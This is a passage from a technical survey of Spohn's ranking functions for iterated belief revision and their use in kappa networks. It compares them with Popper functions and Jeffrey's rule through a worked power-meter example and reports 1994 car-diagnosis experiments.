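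Some such addition is unavoidable, because a set of beliefs does not determine how to revise it. Lindström and Rabinowicz, in *On Probabilistic Representation of Nonprobabilistic Belief Revision*, imagine two people, Castor and Pollux, who are certain of the same things, including x and y. Castor also considers r very probable, and r supports x. Pollux considers s very probable, and s supports y. If both learn that x and y are not both true, Castor may reasonably keep x while Pollux keeps y.

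Spohn represents the ordering by sorting possible worlds into levels. Level 0 holds the worlds that the person does not disbelieve at all, level 1 the least disbelieved of the others, and so on. After learning A, the person believes that the true world is among the A-worlds on the lowest level that contains any. This rule always gives an answer, but it returns only a set of worlds, and the person needs a new ordering to handle the next surprise. Spohn observed that Popper measures have the same defect, because they stand to probability measures as these orderings stand to sets of beliefs.

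He tried two ways to produce the new ordering. One moves all the A-worlds ahead of all the others and otherwise keeps the old order. The other moves only the best A-worlds to the front. The table shows the result of each for the power network after the electrician sees M=off. Each world gives the settings of power, meter and light, in that order. At the start, a wrong meter is one level less credible than normal operation, a stray light is two levels less credible, and both faults together are three levels less credible.

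| Level | At the start | All M=off settings moved ahead | Only the best M=off setting moved ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (on, on, on), (on, on, off), (off, off, off) | (off, off, off) | (off, off, off) |
| 1 | (on, off, on), (on, off, off), (off, on, off) | (on, off, on), (on, off, off) | (on, on, on), (on, on, off) |
| 2 | (off, off, on) | (off, off, on) | (on, off, on), (on, off, off), (off, on, off) |
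| 3 | (off, on, on) | (on, on, on), (on, on, off) | (off, off, on) |
| 4 | | (off, on, off) | (off, on, on) |
| 5 | | (off, on, on) | |

Moving every M=off setting ahead destroys information. Because the rule closes up empty levels, the result would be the same if (off, on, on) had started on level 2 instead of level 3, so nobody can work back from the new ordering to the old one.

The order of learning also matters where it should not. Suppose the electrician sees M=on and then L=on, two consistent observations that confirm all is well. If the electrician later learns that one of them was wrong, under this rule he or she will keep L=on and give up M=on. If the observations had come in the opposite order, the electrician would keep M=on and give up L=on. Spohn accepted that order may matter when pieces of information conflict, but thought it should not when they simply accumulate.

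His third objection was that the rule makes every observation almost impossible to overturn. After one look at the meter, the rule ranks even a light with a secret battery (level 2) as more credible than a misread dial with everything working normally (level 3).

Moving only the best setting ahead has the opposite fault. Suppose the electrician who has seen M=off then sees that the light is on. The best setting with L=on is (on, on, on), so the electrician concludes that the meter shows "on" and drops the earlier reading because one of its expected consequences failed. In *Iterated Belief Revision, Revised*, Jin and Thielscher point out that the AGM postulates, even with the widely accepted ones that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl later added for repeated revision, permit rules under which one contradiction cancels everything recently learned. They propose a further postulate to rule this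 out.

Spohn concluded that a revision rule must take as a further input how firmly the person accepts the new information. He also concluded that the empty levels have to stay, so the distances between worlds matter as well as their order.

### Ranks and the rule for revising them

A ranking function κ gives every possible world a whole number, its degree of disbelief, and gives at least one world 0. (Spohn called it an ordinal conditional function and allowed infinite ordinal numbers too.) A proposition has the rank of its least disbelieved world:

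κ(A) = the smallest κ(w) among the worlds w in A.

It follows that κ(A or B) is the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B), and that A and not-A cannot both have positive rank. A person believes A when κ(not-A) is above 0, and that number is the firmness of the belief. If κ(A) = 0, the person does not disbelieve A but may not believe it either.

Spohn compares probability to a contest for territory and ranks to a race. A proposition's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the possibilities it contains, just as a team's territory is the total its members hold. Its rank is that of its least disbelieved possibility, as if a team were placed by its fastest runner. The other possibilities still matter because evidence may rule out the leading one, and the proposition's new rank then depends on the best one left.

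Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

This number is defined for every non-empty A, including propositions that the person firmly disbelieves. To revise by A with firmness α, one shifts the two halves of the ranking separately:

- a world w in A gets the new rank κ(w given A)
- a world w outside A gets the new rank α + κ(w given not-A)

The rule shifts the two halves relative to each other but preserves the differences in rank within each. Because the result is another ranking function, the rule can be applied again.

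The electrician's first glance at the meter (M=off) was hasty, so it gets firmness 2. Seeing the light (L=on) and taking a second, careful look at the meter (M=on) each get firmness 3.

| Power, meter, light | Start | After M=off | After L=on | After M=on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| on, on, off | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| on, off, on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| on, off, off | 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
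| off, on, on | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| off, on, off | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| off, off, on | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| off, off, off | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

After the first glance, the electrician believes that the power and the light are off. The lit lamp contradicts this, since L=on has rank 1. The update subtracts 1 from the ranks of the four settings with the light on and adds 3 to the ranks of the four with it off. This leaves (on, off, on) at rank 0, so the electrician now believes the meter is wrong. Belief in M=off also weakens from firmness 2 to 1, because the light is evidence against it. The second look at the meter is also a surprise, since M=on has rank 1. The electrician now accepts (on, on, on), with nothing broken, and believes with firmness 3 that the power is on. This last step has no counterpart in the Popper measure, which would have to condition on M=on and M=off together.

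The same rule covers changes other than learning A. If the person already believes A with firmness 5, revising with α = 2 weakens the belief, and α = 0 suspends it. An electrician could therefore withdraw the first reading without reloading anything.

The rule does not determine α. As in Jeffrey's rule, α describes the belief that results from the experience, not the strength of the evidence. A vague report against a very firm belief should probably weaken the belief without overturning it, but the person has to judge that before applying the rule. Spohn argued that any theory of rational revision has this limit, because experience first changes some of a person's beliefs and the theory can only describe how the rest should adjust. Following Jeffrey, he extended his rule to inputs with many alternatives, each with its own new rank.

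### Reversing, reordering and independence

Spohn proved that his rule avoids the failures of the two rejected ones. Every revision is reversible. If κ(A) was 0 and κ(not-A) was β before a revision by A, then revising by A again with firmness β restores every rank. In the table, M=on began with rank 0, so revising the second column by M=off with firmness 0 gives back the first. To reverse a step, a person has to remember only one number, whereas conditioning a probability measure erases everything outside the evidence.

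Spohn proved that revising by A and then B gives the same result as revising by B and then A if the person initially disbelieves none of three combinations: A with B, A without B, and B without A. The meter and the light do not meet this condition, since M=off with L=on starts at rank 1. If the electrician sees M=on (firmness 2) and then L=on (firmness 3), belief in M=on ends with firmness 3, because the light reinforces it. In the opposite order, it ends with firmness 2, because the last step sets it to 2. Spohn mentions that more general conditions would also suffice, but some dependence on order remains whenever the inputs specify final firmnesses. Order stops mattering if one instead adds a fixed number to the ranks of the worlds that conflict with each observation and then subtracts the minimum rank from every world, much as virtual evidence multiplies probabilities by likelihoods.

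The theorems on independence matter more for Bayesian networks. With orderings alone, the best definition of independence Spohn could find made every believed proposition independent of every proposition on which the person had no view. He thought this counted far too many propositions as independent. With ranks, two variables are independent if κ(x and y) = κ(x) + κ(y) for all their values, and independent given z if the same holds for the ranks given z. Spohn proved counterparts of the main laws of probabilistic independence for this definition, including intersection, which in probability theory needs strictly positive probabilities.

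In the power network, the starting ranks remove the extra independence that the zeros created between light and power given the meter. Given M=off, P=off and L=on together have rank 2, which is more than the sum of their separate ranks, 0 and 1. The independence that the graph does imply, between meter and light given the power, still holds. It now holds even at P=off and M=on, where the conditional probability was undefined. Given P=off, M=on has rank 1, L=on has rank 2, and both together have rank 3, the sum of the two.

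### Ranks as orders of magnitude

The laws of ranks closely parallel those of probability, with the minimum replacing addition, addition replacing multiplication, and subtraction replacing division. Spohn explained this parallel with infinitesimals, an idea he credited largely to the statistician Kurt Weichselberger. If every proposition's probability is of the same order of magnitude as some power of an infinitesimal ε, the exponent can serve as the proposition's rank. A proposition with probability 0.855ε then has rank 1, and one with probability ε² has rank 2. Propositions that are independent under the probabilities are also independent under the ranks.

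Revision carries over as well. If M=on is given the new probability ε² instead of zero and Jeffrey's rule is applied, each M=on setting keeps a positive probability, and the exponents change exactly as they did in the table after the first glance. Spohn's rule is therefore Jeffrey's rule when only orders of magnitude count, and probability can handle repeated revision provided that no observation reduces its alternatives to zero. Harper had conceded in the 1970s that Jeffrey's approach has this advantage over accepting evidence outright, but he thought the idea of accepted evidence was too useful to abandon.

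Researchers have since developed probabilistic versions in detail. Hansson's *Iterated AGM Revision Based on Probability Revision* (2023) counts a proposition as fully believed if its probability is at most infinitesimally below 1, so the person can still give it up later. Delgrande and colleagues (2025) also allow belief at probabilities below 1, and use Jeffrey's rule to connect their account with repeated revision.

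Replacing infinitesimal probabilities with ranks discards their coefficients. With probabilities of ε for a wrong meter and 3ε for a stray light, the power was still more likely on than off after the clash. Both faults have rank 1, so an electrician who uses only ranks has no opinion about the power. But the designer never has to say whether one fault is three times as likely as the other.

To keep both kinds of information, Spohn suggested functions whose values are pairs of a rank and a real number between 0 and 1. He considered the combination fairly straightforward and did not work it out. After the first glance, rank 2 in the table contains two settings that began at rank 0 and one that began at rank 2. Probabilities normalised separately within each old rank, as in the ordered list of measures, do not determine how these three compare. The designer therefore needs weights that are comparable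 across ranks, such as the coefficients of powers of ε, and has to give each observation a coefficient as well as a firmness.

### Why no possible proposition may have the maximal rank

Spohn leaves the empty proposition without a rank, although he could have given it a number larger than all the others. He does not let any possible proposition take such a value. Under his rules, a proposition disbelieved to the maximal degree would stay that way forever, since subtracting a finite number from infinity leaves infinity. This would be the same problem that probability theory has with propositions of probability zero.

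This ban separates Spohn's theory from a close predecessor, the economist G. L. S. Shackle's theory of "potential surprise". Shackle measured surprise on a scale from 0 to 1 and, like Spohn, gave a disjunction the smaller of its parts' values, but he freely assigned the maximum. The philosopher Isaac Levi assigned the maximum to everything incompatible with a person's corpus of knowledge and, according to Spohn, had trouble stating how that corpus should change. Shackle also set the surprise of "A and B" equal to the surprise of A or the surprise of B given A, whichever is larger, while Spohn adds the corresponding ranks. In a later summary of his paper, Spohn wrote that his predecessors had failed to explain conditional ranks properly.

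The ban on infinite ranks for possible propositions plays the part that Carnap's regularity plays for probabilities, but it is much easier to satisfy. *Belief Revision II* (2013) notes that a ranking function can give every outcome a finite rank even when there are uncountably many, for example by giving them all rank 0. It nevertheless allows possible propositions to have infinite rank, and stipulates that every non-empty proposition has rank 0 conditional on such a proposition. Conditional ranks are then always defined, but someone who learns a proposition A of infinite rank ends up with no substantive opinions, not even the belief that A is true.

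The ban applies to evidence too. Entering M=off as certain would correspond to giving it infinite firmness. Anyone who wants to be able to revise again has to enter every observation, however clear, with a finite firmness.

### Keeping the prior and recomputing

A defender of ordinary probability can reply that a reasoner does not have to update from the latest posterior. The electrician could keep the original two-place function and a record of everything observed, and condition the original function on the whole record whenever a new observation arrives. Huang and Darwiche's method for withdrawing an observation works in much the same way.

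Harper's own proposal partly has this structure. It includes a fixed "confirmation function", an idea of Carnap's, which gives the degrees of belief a person should have given their total evidence. A person's actual beliefs come from applying this function to everything they currently accept. But when a new observation contradicts what they accept, the function does not determine which of the accepted propositions to discard. To store that information, Harper added conditional propositions of the form "if A were true, B would be". A person accepts such a conditional if the smallest change of belief needed to accept A also includes accepting B. After learning C, the person can use the conditionals they accept given C to work out how to respond to A.

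Before the construction was printed, Robert Stalnaker showed in a letter to Harper that it failed. Harper reports the result in a note added in proof. After someone learns a proposition A of positive probability, any proposition B that A reduced to probability zero has to count as absurd, so that person cannot make the correction for which Harper had built the models. Harper proposed to let the meaning of a conditional vary with what the person accepts. Spohn thought this approach was misguided anyway. He believed the problem lay in how the theory represents the state of belief, and he saw no reason why solving it should require a richer set of propositions to believe.

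The file of evidence has the same difficulty even without conditionals. Once it contains both M=off and M=on, the electrician must delete an entry before conditioning. Always deleting the older entry would let a careless glance override a careful measurement. Deleting the less reliable one requires a record of how firmly the electrician accepted each entry, which is the parameter Spohn introduced.

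The reply works better if the file records "at first glance the needle seemed to be at off" and "at the second look it seemed to be at on", because these reports do not contradict each other. Suppose a first glance is right 9 times in 10 and a second look 99 times in 100, and we add both reports to the original power network with all its zeros. The two reports and L=on together have probability 0.855 × 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.085, so ordinary conditioning works. It makes P=on and M=on certain, in agreement with the ranks.

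Dating the propositions can have a similar effect. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part II* replaces each proposition p with "p is true at time m", one for each time m. If the needle moved between the two readings, dated propositions can describe the change without contradiction. They don't help if the needle stood still and the electrician misread it.

This version rebuts the claim that a probabilistic reasoner cannot revise twice, but the designer has to foresee each way of being mistaken and assign it a number in advance, and the reasoner can never revise the prior itself. Spohn made a similar complaint about a scheme by Gärdenfors, in which beliefs change repeatedly under a fixed ordering of epistemic importance. Spohn considered the ordering part of the person's state, and so open to change. The file also grows with the story, whereas the ranking in the table stays at eight numbers.

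Even with this reply, current probabilities are not all there is to a state of belief, because two people with the same probabilities but different files of past evidence may respond differently to the next observation. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, builds this into the definition of a belief state by representing it as a function that takes whole sequences of inputs. Spohn's argument establishes that a state of belief needs more structure than a single probability measure, but leaves open whether that structure should be a history, a two-place function or a ranking.

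### A rule that returns a new Popper function

The other reply keeps Popper functions and adds the missing rule. Lindström and Rabinowicz describe the simplest way, which is to assign a Popper function to every probability measure in advance. After each revision, the person looks up the function assigned to the new measure and uses it for the next revision. This permits any number of revisions, but none can depend on how the person arrived at the current measure. Two electricians who are both certain of (on, off, on) must respond the same way to the same surprise, even if one became certain by trusting the meter and the other by trusting the light.

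A rule can instead build the new function from the old one. After learning E, define

P′(A given B) = P(A given B and E) if B is compatible with E, and P(A given B) otherwise.

If P is a full Popper measure, so is P′. The only case of Rényi's second axiom that needs care is when C is compatible with E but "B and C" is not, and then both sides of the equation are zero. After M=off, then L=on, then M=on, the rule drops the first reading, keeps the sighting of the light, and gives probability 1 to the power being on and the meter working. Popper functions can therefore handle the electrician's story without ranks.

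However, this is the probabilistic counterpart of the first ordering rule that Spohn rejected, and it has the same faults. It puts everything compatible with the latest observation ahead of everything else. If the electrician sees M=on and L=on and later learns that one of the observations was wrong, he or she has to give up whichever came first. The rule also provides no way to accept a weak observation less firmly than a strong one. A cumulative rule, under which anything once accepted stays accepted, would avoid favouring the latest observation, but only by preventing the electrician from correcting an observation after a second look.

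Later work went beyond this simple rule. Arló-Costa and Parikh (1999), in *Two place probabilites, beliefs and belief revision*, use two-place probabilities to define belief revision, even by propositions of probability zero. Baltag and Smets (2008), in *Probabilistic dynamic belief revision*, develop a theory of belief change for finite conditional probabilities of the Popper and Rényi kind. The closest response to Spohn is Boutilier's (1995). *On the Revision of Probabilistic Belief States* gives two methods for turning one Popper function into another and applies them to repeated revision. One method uses only the structure already in the Popper function, while the other adds probabilities to Spohn's ranks, much as Spohn had sketched in 1988.

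## Ranks inside Bayesian networks, 1988 to 1996

Spohn's rule revises a list of ranks with one entry for every possible world. The power network has only eight worlds, but a network of 30 on/off variables has more than a billion. Builders of Bayesian networks could use ranks only if they could split this list into small tables, as they do with a probability distribution. In 1988 Spohn presented his theory to AI researchers in *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*. *Parallel Belief Revision* (Hunter, 1988) showed how to split the list.

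### From one list to many tables

Hunter gives each variable a table of ranks for its own values combined with those of its parents. In the power network, one such table covers the power and the meter, and another covers the power and the light. The rank of a complete setting is then

κ(p, m, l) = κ(p, m) + κ(p, l) − κ(p).

The last term is there because both tables include the rank of p. The equation holds because the meter and the light are independent in Spohn's sense, given the power.

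A change to one variable's ranks spreads from table to table. When it reaches a table through a variable Y, the new rank of each row is the new rank of its Y value, y, plus the old rank of its other values given y. Each table therefore needs a message from only one neighbour, and separate branches of the network can update at the same time. Hunter proved this for graphs with at most one path between any two variables. He had a working version in Lisp and was testing another for a parallel computer.

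Simultaneous observations are harder to handle because, under Spohn's rule, the order of revisions can affect the result. Hunter avoids this by treating observations as certain, giving rank ∞ to every world that conflicts with them. Hunter's method passes on only the changes that each observation makes to the ranks. The method adds up the changes that reach each table and finally subtracts the table's smallest entry, so the order doesn't matter. For an uncertain observation, the user adds a child node that represents the report, as with virtual evidence in a Bayesian network.

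Infinite ranks bring back the limit Spohn wanted to avoid. An electrician who may later want to enter M=on has to record M=off as a report of this kind, not as certain.

Goldszmidt and Pearl (1992), in *Rank-based Systems*, proposed a broader approach that covers evidence and actions as well as belief revision. They gave a fuller account in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling* (1996). Their tables hold conditional ranks, with one row for each setting of a variable's parents. The smallest entry in a row must be 0, whereas the entries in a row of probabilities must sum to 1. The rank of a complete setting is the sum of the matching entries:

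κ(x₁, …, xₙ) = κ(x₁ given its parents) + … + κ(xₙ given its parents).

A designer can fill in each row separately, and the result is always a ranking function with the independences the graph implies. Researchers came to call such a network a kappa network.

Goldszmidt and Pearl use an example from car repair to show why the graph matters. Suppose the only information is that turning the key normally starts a car, but not if the battery is dead. Without a graph, one could give each world the lowest rank these two rules allow. A dead battery then has rank 0 by itself but rank 1 once somebody turns the key, so turning the key becomes a reason to think the battery is good. If the graph makes key and battery separate parents of "car starts", the rank of "key turned and battery dead" must equal the sum of the ranks of "key turned" and "battery dead", which removes the spurious connection.

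Many AI researchers at the time preferred to order worlds from more to less credible without using numbers. Spohn had rejected two rules for revising such an ordering. Hunter (1991), in *Non-monotonic Reasoning and the Reversibility of Belief Change*, gave a more general argument. He assumed that new information replaces what one learned before if it is more specific or contradicts it. Any rule that meets both conditions must sometimes turn two different orderings into the same one. No later change of mind about the same proposition can then restore both, so some revisions are irreversible. A network also has to add entries from different tables, which an ordering without numbers does not allow.

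### What a rank in a table stands for

Goldszmidt and Pearl adopt Spohn's link between ranks and orders of magnitude, so that a rank of k stands for a probability of order εᵏ. They compare this to the way engineers round a quantity to its most significant figure, though a rank records only the position of that figure. They also suggest calling the negation of a proposition "believed" if the proposition has rank 1, "strongly believed" if it has rank 2, and "very strongly believed" if it has rank 3.

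The power network shows how this reading leads to the arithmetic of ranks. Suppose its designer replaces the original probabilities with these ranks:

| Entry | Rank | Order of probability |
|---|---|---|
| P=off | 1 | ε |
| Meter shows the wrong state | 2 | ε² |
| L=on when the power is off | 3 | ε³ |
| L=off when the power is on | 1 | ε |
| All other entries | 0 | close to 1 |

The probability of P=on together with M=off and L=on is a product of three table entries. If the small entries are exact powers of ε, it is

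(1 − ε) · ε² · (1 − ε) = ε² − 2ε³ + ε⁴.

When ε is tiny, the first term dominates, so the rank is 2. This is the sum of the three ranks 0, 2 and 0, because multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents. For P=off the product is ε · (1 − ε²) · ε³ = ε⁴ − ε⁶, which has rank 1 + 0 + 3 = 4.

The probability of the evidence is the sum of the two products, ε² − 2ε³ + 2ε⁴ − ε⁶. Its largest term is again ε², so its rank is 2, the smaller of 2 and 4. Adding probabilities thus corresponds to taking the minimum of their ranks. Dividing by the probability of the evidence corresponds to subtracting its rank, which gives P=on rank 0 and P=off rank 2.

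### The meter, the light and a technician

The electrician who has seen M=off and L=on therefore believes with firmness 2 that the power is on and the meter is wrong. If a technician then says the power is off, and a mistake by the technician has rank 3, the report adds 3 to the total for P=on and nothing to the total for P=off. The table shows the electrician's beliefs from the start, with the weights from the original probabilistic network for comparison.

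| Evidence so far | Total rank of P=on | Total rank of P=off | Belief about the power | Original weights (on, off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | on, firmness 1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| M=off | 2 | 1 | off, firmness 1 | 0, 0.1 |
| M=off, L=on | 2 | 4 | on, firmness 2 | 0, 0 |
| The same, and the technician says "off" | 5 | 4 | off, firmness 1 | 0, 0 |

Each new piece of evidence reverses the belief about the power. After the technician's report, the best explanation is that the meter was right and the light has its own supply. In the probabilistic version, the second observation reduces both weights to zero. Updating on the technician's report only multiplies those zeros, so the answer stays at 0/0 however reliable the technician is.

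The kappa network produces this improvement because somebody decided that a wrong meter is possible, with rank 2, and that a stray light is possible, with rank 3. Ranks alone would not produce it. *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 1994) gives a procedure for translating probabilities into ranks, in which every zero becomes ∞. If we applied it to the original power network, both totals would be infinite after M=off and L=on. By Goldszmidt and Pearl's definition, everything has rank ∞ given evidence of rank ∞, so both states of the power would be infinitely disbelieved, which is no more useful than giving both probability zero.

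Small positive probabilities would also work. If ε is 0.1 and the table entries are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.1, the odds after M=off and L=on are about 82 to 1 that the power is on. If a technician who is wrong once in a thousand times then reports that the power is off, the odds become about 12 to 1 that it is off. The advantage of ranks is that the designer chooses among a few whole numbers and doesn't have to justify choosing 0.001 over 0.002.

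The result also depends on whether the technician considered only his own test or took all the evidence into account, a distinction Goldszmidt and Pearl draw. The table assumes he considered only his own test, so his report shifts the balance between the two totals by 3, from 2 in favour of "on" to 1 in favour of "off". Independent reports of this kind add up, so a second, equally reliable technician would raise the firmness of P=off to 4. If the technician had already allowed for the meter and the light, the electrician should adopt the stated firmness of 3, as in Spohn's original rule.

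The same tables can describe an action. If the electrician pushes the needle to "off" by hand, its position is no longer evidence about the power. Pearl's *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993) and his later work with Goldszmidt therefore replace the meter's ordinary table for that action. P=on keeps rank 0 and P=off keeps rank 1, so the electrician still believes that the power is on, whereas seeing the needle at "off" would have reversed that belief. The calculation for an action doesn't subtract the rank of M=off, so it would work even if the original table gave a wrong reading rank ∞, but it doesn't help someone who only observed the meter.

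### Two experiments with a car that will not start

The ε reading is exact only when ε is infinitely small, but real failure rates are not infinitely small. In 1994, two groups tested how much accuracy is lost as a result. Both took an existing Bayesian network for diagnosing a car that would not start, translated its probabilities into ranks, and compared the answers.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt gave a probability p the rank k for which εᵏ⁺¹ < p ≤ εᵏ. With ε = 0.2, for example, 0.3 has rank 0, 0.1 has rank 1 and 0.01 has rank 2. Their network had six possible faults, one each in the alternator, battery, fuel pump, petrol supply, spark plugs and starter. The engine never started, and they varied whether the fuel gauge read empty, whether the lights worked and whether the engine turned over. In each of the eight resulting cases, they ordered the faults once by probability and once by rank.

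With ε = 0.2, the ranks and the probabilities ordered the faults the same way in all eight cases, apart from ties among the ranks. With ε = 0.02, the ranks put the wrong fault first in three cases. In all three, the fuel gauge read empty and lack of petrol was the most probable fault, but the ranks put the fuel pump first. The researchers traced this to the table for whether the engine starts. With the smaller ε, four of its rows gave both "starts" and "does not start" rank 0, so those rows no longer showed which outcome was more likely.

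The kappa network matched the probabilities less well on strength of belief than on the order of the faults. As a second test, they computed the probabilities first and translated only the final answers into ranks, again with ε = 0.02. In four of the eight cases, the kappa network implied a belief that the fuel pump was faulty, while the translated probabilities implied no belief either way. In the three cases where the kappa network put the wrong fault on top, it even implied that the petrol supply was fine although the gauge read empty, which would have led a mechanic to open up the fuel pump.

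Choosing ε therefore involves a trade-off. If ε is very small, the arithmetic of ranks is nearly exact, but most ordinary probabilities get rank 0 and the ranks carry little information. Darwiche and Goldszmidt point out that if every probability lies between 0.05 and 0.95, the translation may show only that everything is possible. A larger ε preserves more distinctions but makes the arithmetic less accurate.

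Henrion, Provan and colleagues ran a larger test in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994). Their network had nine named faults, three nodes for unlisted causes, and ten possible findings. For each of the twelve faults, they wrote down the most likely value of every finding, then removed the findings one at a time, starting with the most expensive to obtain. They left out any finding that was itself the fault in question. This gave 116 test cases with one to ten findings each.

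They scored the numerical network by the probability it gave to the true fault. The kappa network scored 1/n if the true fault was one of the n faults with the lowest rank, and 0 otherwise. In a preliminary test on 72 cases, ε values of 0.1 and 0.2 scored equally well and better than smaller values, so they used 0.1.

With the original fault probabilities, which averaged 0.00036, the two networks performed almost equally. Each network's average score rose from about 0.15 with one finding to about 0.47 with ten. The average number of faults tied for the lowest rank fell from 7 to 1.21.

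Henrion and colleagues then made the faults more common by multiplying their prior odds by factors of 10 to 1,000. The scores remained almost indistinguishable up to an average prior fault probability of about 0.033. The kappa network was clearly worse at 0.089, the next value they tried, and worse still at 0.214. They concluded that ranks suit the diagnosis of most machines and electronic devices, and perhaps some diseases with a prior below 1 per cent. They cautioned that they had tested only one simple network, with few loops and short chains.

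Their scoring method also favours the ranks. Suppose the evidence leaves two faults with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A network that reports these figures scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. One that reports only the more likely fault averages 0.6, although it gives the mechanic less information. The nearly equal scores are good evidence that the ranks usually identified the right leading faults, but poor evidence that they showed how uncertain the diagnosis was. Darwiche and Goldszmidt's comparison of belief strengths suggests that the ranks did not show this uncertainty.

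Neither experiment tested evidence of probability zero, since the numerical networks produced an answer in every case. Such a test would require designers to give finite ranks to events that a probability table had ruled out, and then check whether the resulting diagnoses were right. The experiments also did not test whether experts find ranks easier to supply than probabilities, because both groups computed their ranks from numbers that experts had already given.

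### What a minimum leaves out

The discrepancies all arise because a proposition's rank is the rank of its best explanation. Adding other explanations of equal or higher rank doesn't change it, however many there are.

Suppose there are 200 independent ways for the light to get power without the mains, each with probability 0.001. With the other figures as above and ε = 0.1, the chance that at least one of them keeps the light on during a power cut is about 0.18. Given M=off and L=on, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 that the power is off. Each way has rank 3, so their minimum is also 3. The totals remain 2 for P=on and 4 for P=off, so the electrician who uses ranks still believes with firmness 2 that the power is on.

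Giang and Shenoy (1999), in *On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions*, found the same fault in the translation rule used by both 1994 experiments. They give an example with four worlds and ε = 0.2:

| World | Probability | Rank by the ε rule | Rank by Giang and Shenoy's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5185 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2308 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1538 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0969 | 1 | 2 |

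The proposition that the true world is 3 or 4 has probability 0.2507, while world 2 has probability 0.2308. But the ε rule gives the proposition rank 1 and world 2 rank 0, so the less probable of the two looks more credible.

Their own rule goes through the worlds from the most to the least probable and raises the rank by one whenever a world is more probable than all the remaining worlds together. A more probable proposition then never gets a higher rank than a less probable one. The ranking can lose a great deal of detail, since every world gets rank 0 if all are equally probable. The rule also needs the probability of each complete world, which Bayesian networks are designed to avoid listing.

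Long chains of influence produce a similar error. Darwiche and Goldszmidt consider a row of true/false variables, each of which matches the one before it with probability 0.8. If the first variable is true, the second is true with probability 0.8, the third with probability 0.68, and the eleventh with probability about 0.503. With ε = 0.2, a mismatch has rank 1. The lowest-ranked way for the eleventh variable to be false is a single mismatch, so under the ranking one should believe with firmness 1 that it is true. The second variable gets the same firmness, because the rank depends only on the lowest-ranked way for a variable to be false and not on how many such ways there are.

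Evidence can still add up in a kappa network, but the predictions it supports may stop getting firmer. In another of their examples, an unlikely cause has many possible effects, each of which normally accompanies it. Each observed effect makes the cause more credible by one rank, and after enough of them one should believe that the cause is present. One should then expect the next effect too, but only with firmness 1, because the cause's failure to produce it always has rank 1. Further observations strengthen belief in the cause without making the next effect any more certain. In the probabilistic version, each observation also makes the next effect a little more probable.

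Goldszmidt (1995), in *Fast Belief Update Using Order-of-Magnitude Probabilities*, attributes these errors to the fact that infinitesimals, unlike real quantities, do not accumulate. His first example is a chain, and his second is a variable that is true only if all its parents are. Suppose, for instance, that a plant works only if all of its 300 valves work, and each valve independently works with probability 0.99. The plant then works with probability about 0.05. With ε = 0.01, a faulty valve has rank 1, and so does "some valve is faulty". An engineer who uses ranks therefore believes that the plant works.

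Goldszmidt and Pearl accept this so that anyone who believes A and believes B also believes "A and B". If small doubts could accumulate, the engineer could believe of each valve that it works without believing that they all do. Goldszmidt and Pearl consider the errors tolerable in everyday reasoning, where chains of inference are short. But the valve example has only one step, so short chains don't prevent these errors when a variable has many parents.

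Keeping the coefficients would solve part of the problem. *An Order of Magnitude Calculus* (Wilson, 1995) defines probabilities that are ratios of polynomials in ε, then a simpler calculus that keeps only their sign and order of magnitude, which makes its probabilities equivalent to ranks. In the fuller version, two explanations of probability ε² add up to 2ε², so together they outweigh a third explanation of probability ε². With ranks, the pair and the third explanation tie at 2.

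Coefficients would not help with the 200 ways of powering the light, where the comparison is roughly between 200ε⁴ for P=off and ε² for P=on. Wilson counts one quantity as greater than another if it is greater for every sufficiently small ε, so ε² counts as greater. But ε² is actually greater only when ε is below about 0.07, and the example used 0.1. No calculus that treats ε as infinitely small can take this threshold into account.

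Goldszmidt proposed using ranks to decide quickly which parts of a probabilistic calculation to skip, a use in which these errors do less damage. His algorithm, Predict, goes through a network once and marks the values that could have rank 0. An ordinary probabilistic method then leaves out the cases that involve other values. The resulting probabilities are too low by at most the total probability of the omitted cases, and the user can see that total.

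He tried this on networks for evaluating plans, with around a hundred or more variables and about 20 million cases. The exact calculation took nine hours. With ε = 0.2, the shortened calculation took about two minutes but lost half the probability on average. With ε = 0.01, it took about six minutes and lost less than 0.002. Predict ran in about 50 milliseconds, but its basic form accepts no evidence, and the small change that Goldszmidt suggests allows evidence only about variables that have no parents. Even with that change, Predict could not use the readings of the meter and the light. Where the tables contain zeros, the probabilistic method that Predict speeds up would still end in 0/0.

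## What a measure must satisfy to run a Bayesian network, 1990 to 2001

A kappa network keeps the graph and tables of a Bayesian network and changes only the arithmetic. During the 1990s, several researchers asked which properties of the arithmetic a network needs and which other measures of uncertainty have them. Their answers help decide whether zero-probability evidence is a good reason to replace probability.

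### Local computation

To find the total weight of P=on in the power network, a program could multiply out the table entries for each of the four settings with the power on, then add the results. Alternatively, it could add the meter's entries (1 + 0), add the light's entries (0.95 + 0.05), and multiply the two sums and 0.9 together. This saves little when the power has two children, but with 30 the first method would take more than a billion products and the second 30 small sums. The second method is correct because a × b + a × c = a × (b + c). Ranks obey a matching law, since the smaller of a + b and a + c is a plus the smaller of b and c.

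Shenoy and Shafer (1990), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Bayesian and Belief-function Propagation*, built a general theory on this law. They use the word "valuation" for any object that carries information about a set of variables, such as a table of weights. One can combine two valuations into a single one about all their variables, or marginalise a valuation, which reduces it to fewer variables. Their four axioms are:

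1. Marginalising a valuation to the variables it already has leaves it unchanged.
2. Marginalising in two steps gives the same result as marginalising in one.
3. The order and grouping of combinations make no difference.
4. Combining G with H and then keeping only G's variables gives the same result as first reducing H to the variables it shares with G and then combining.

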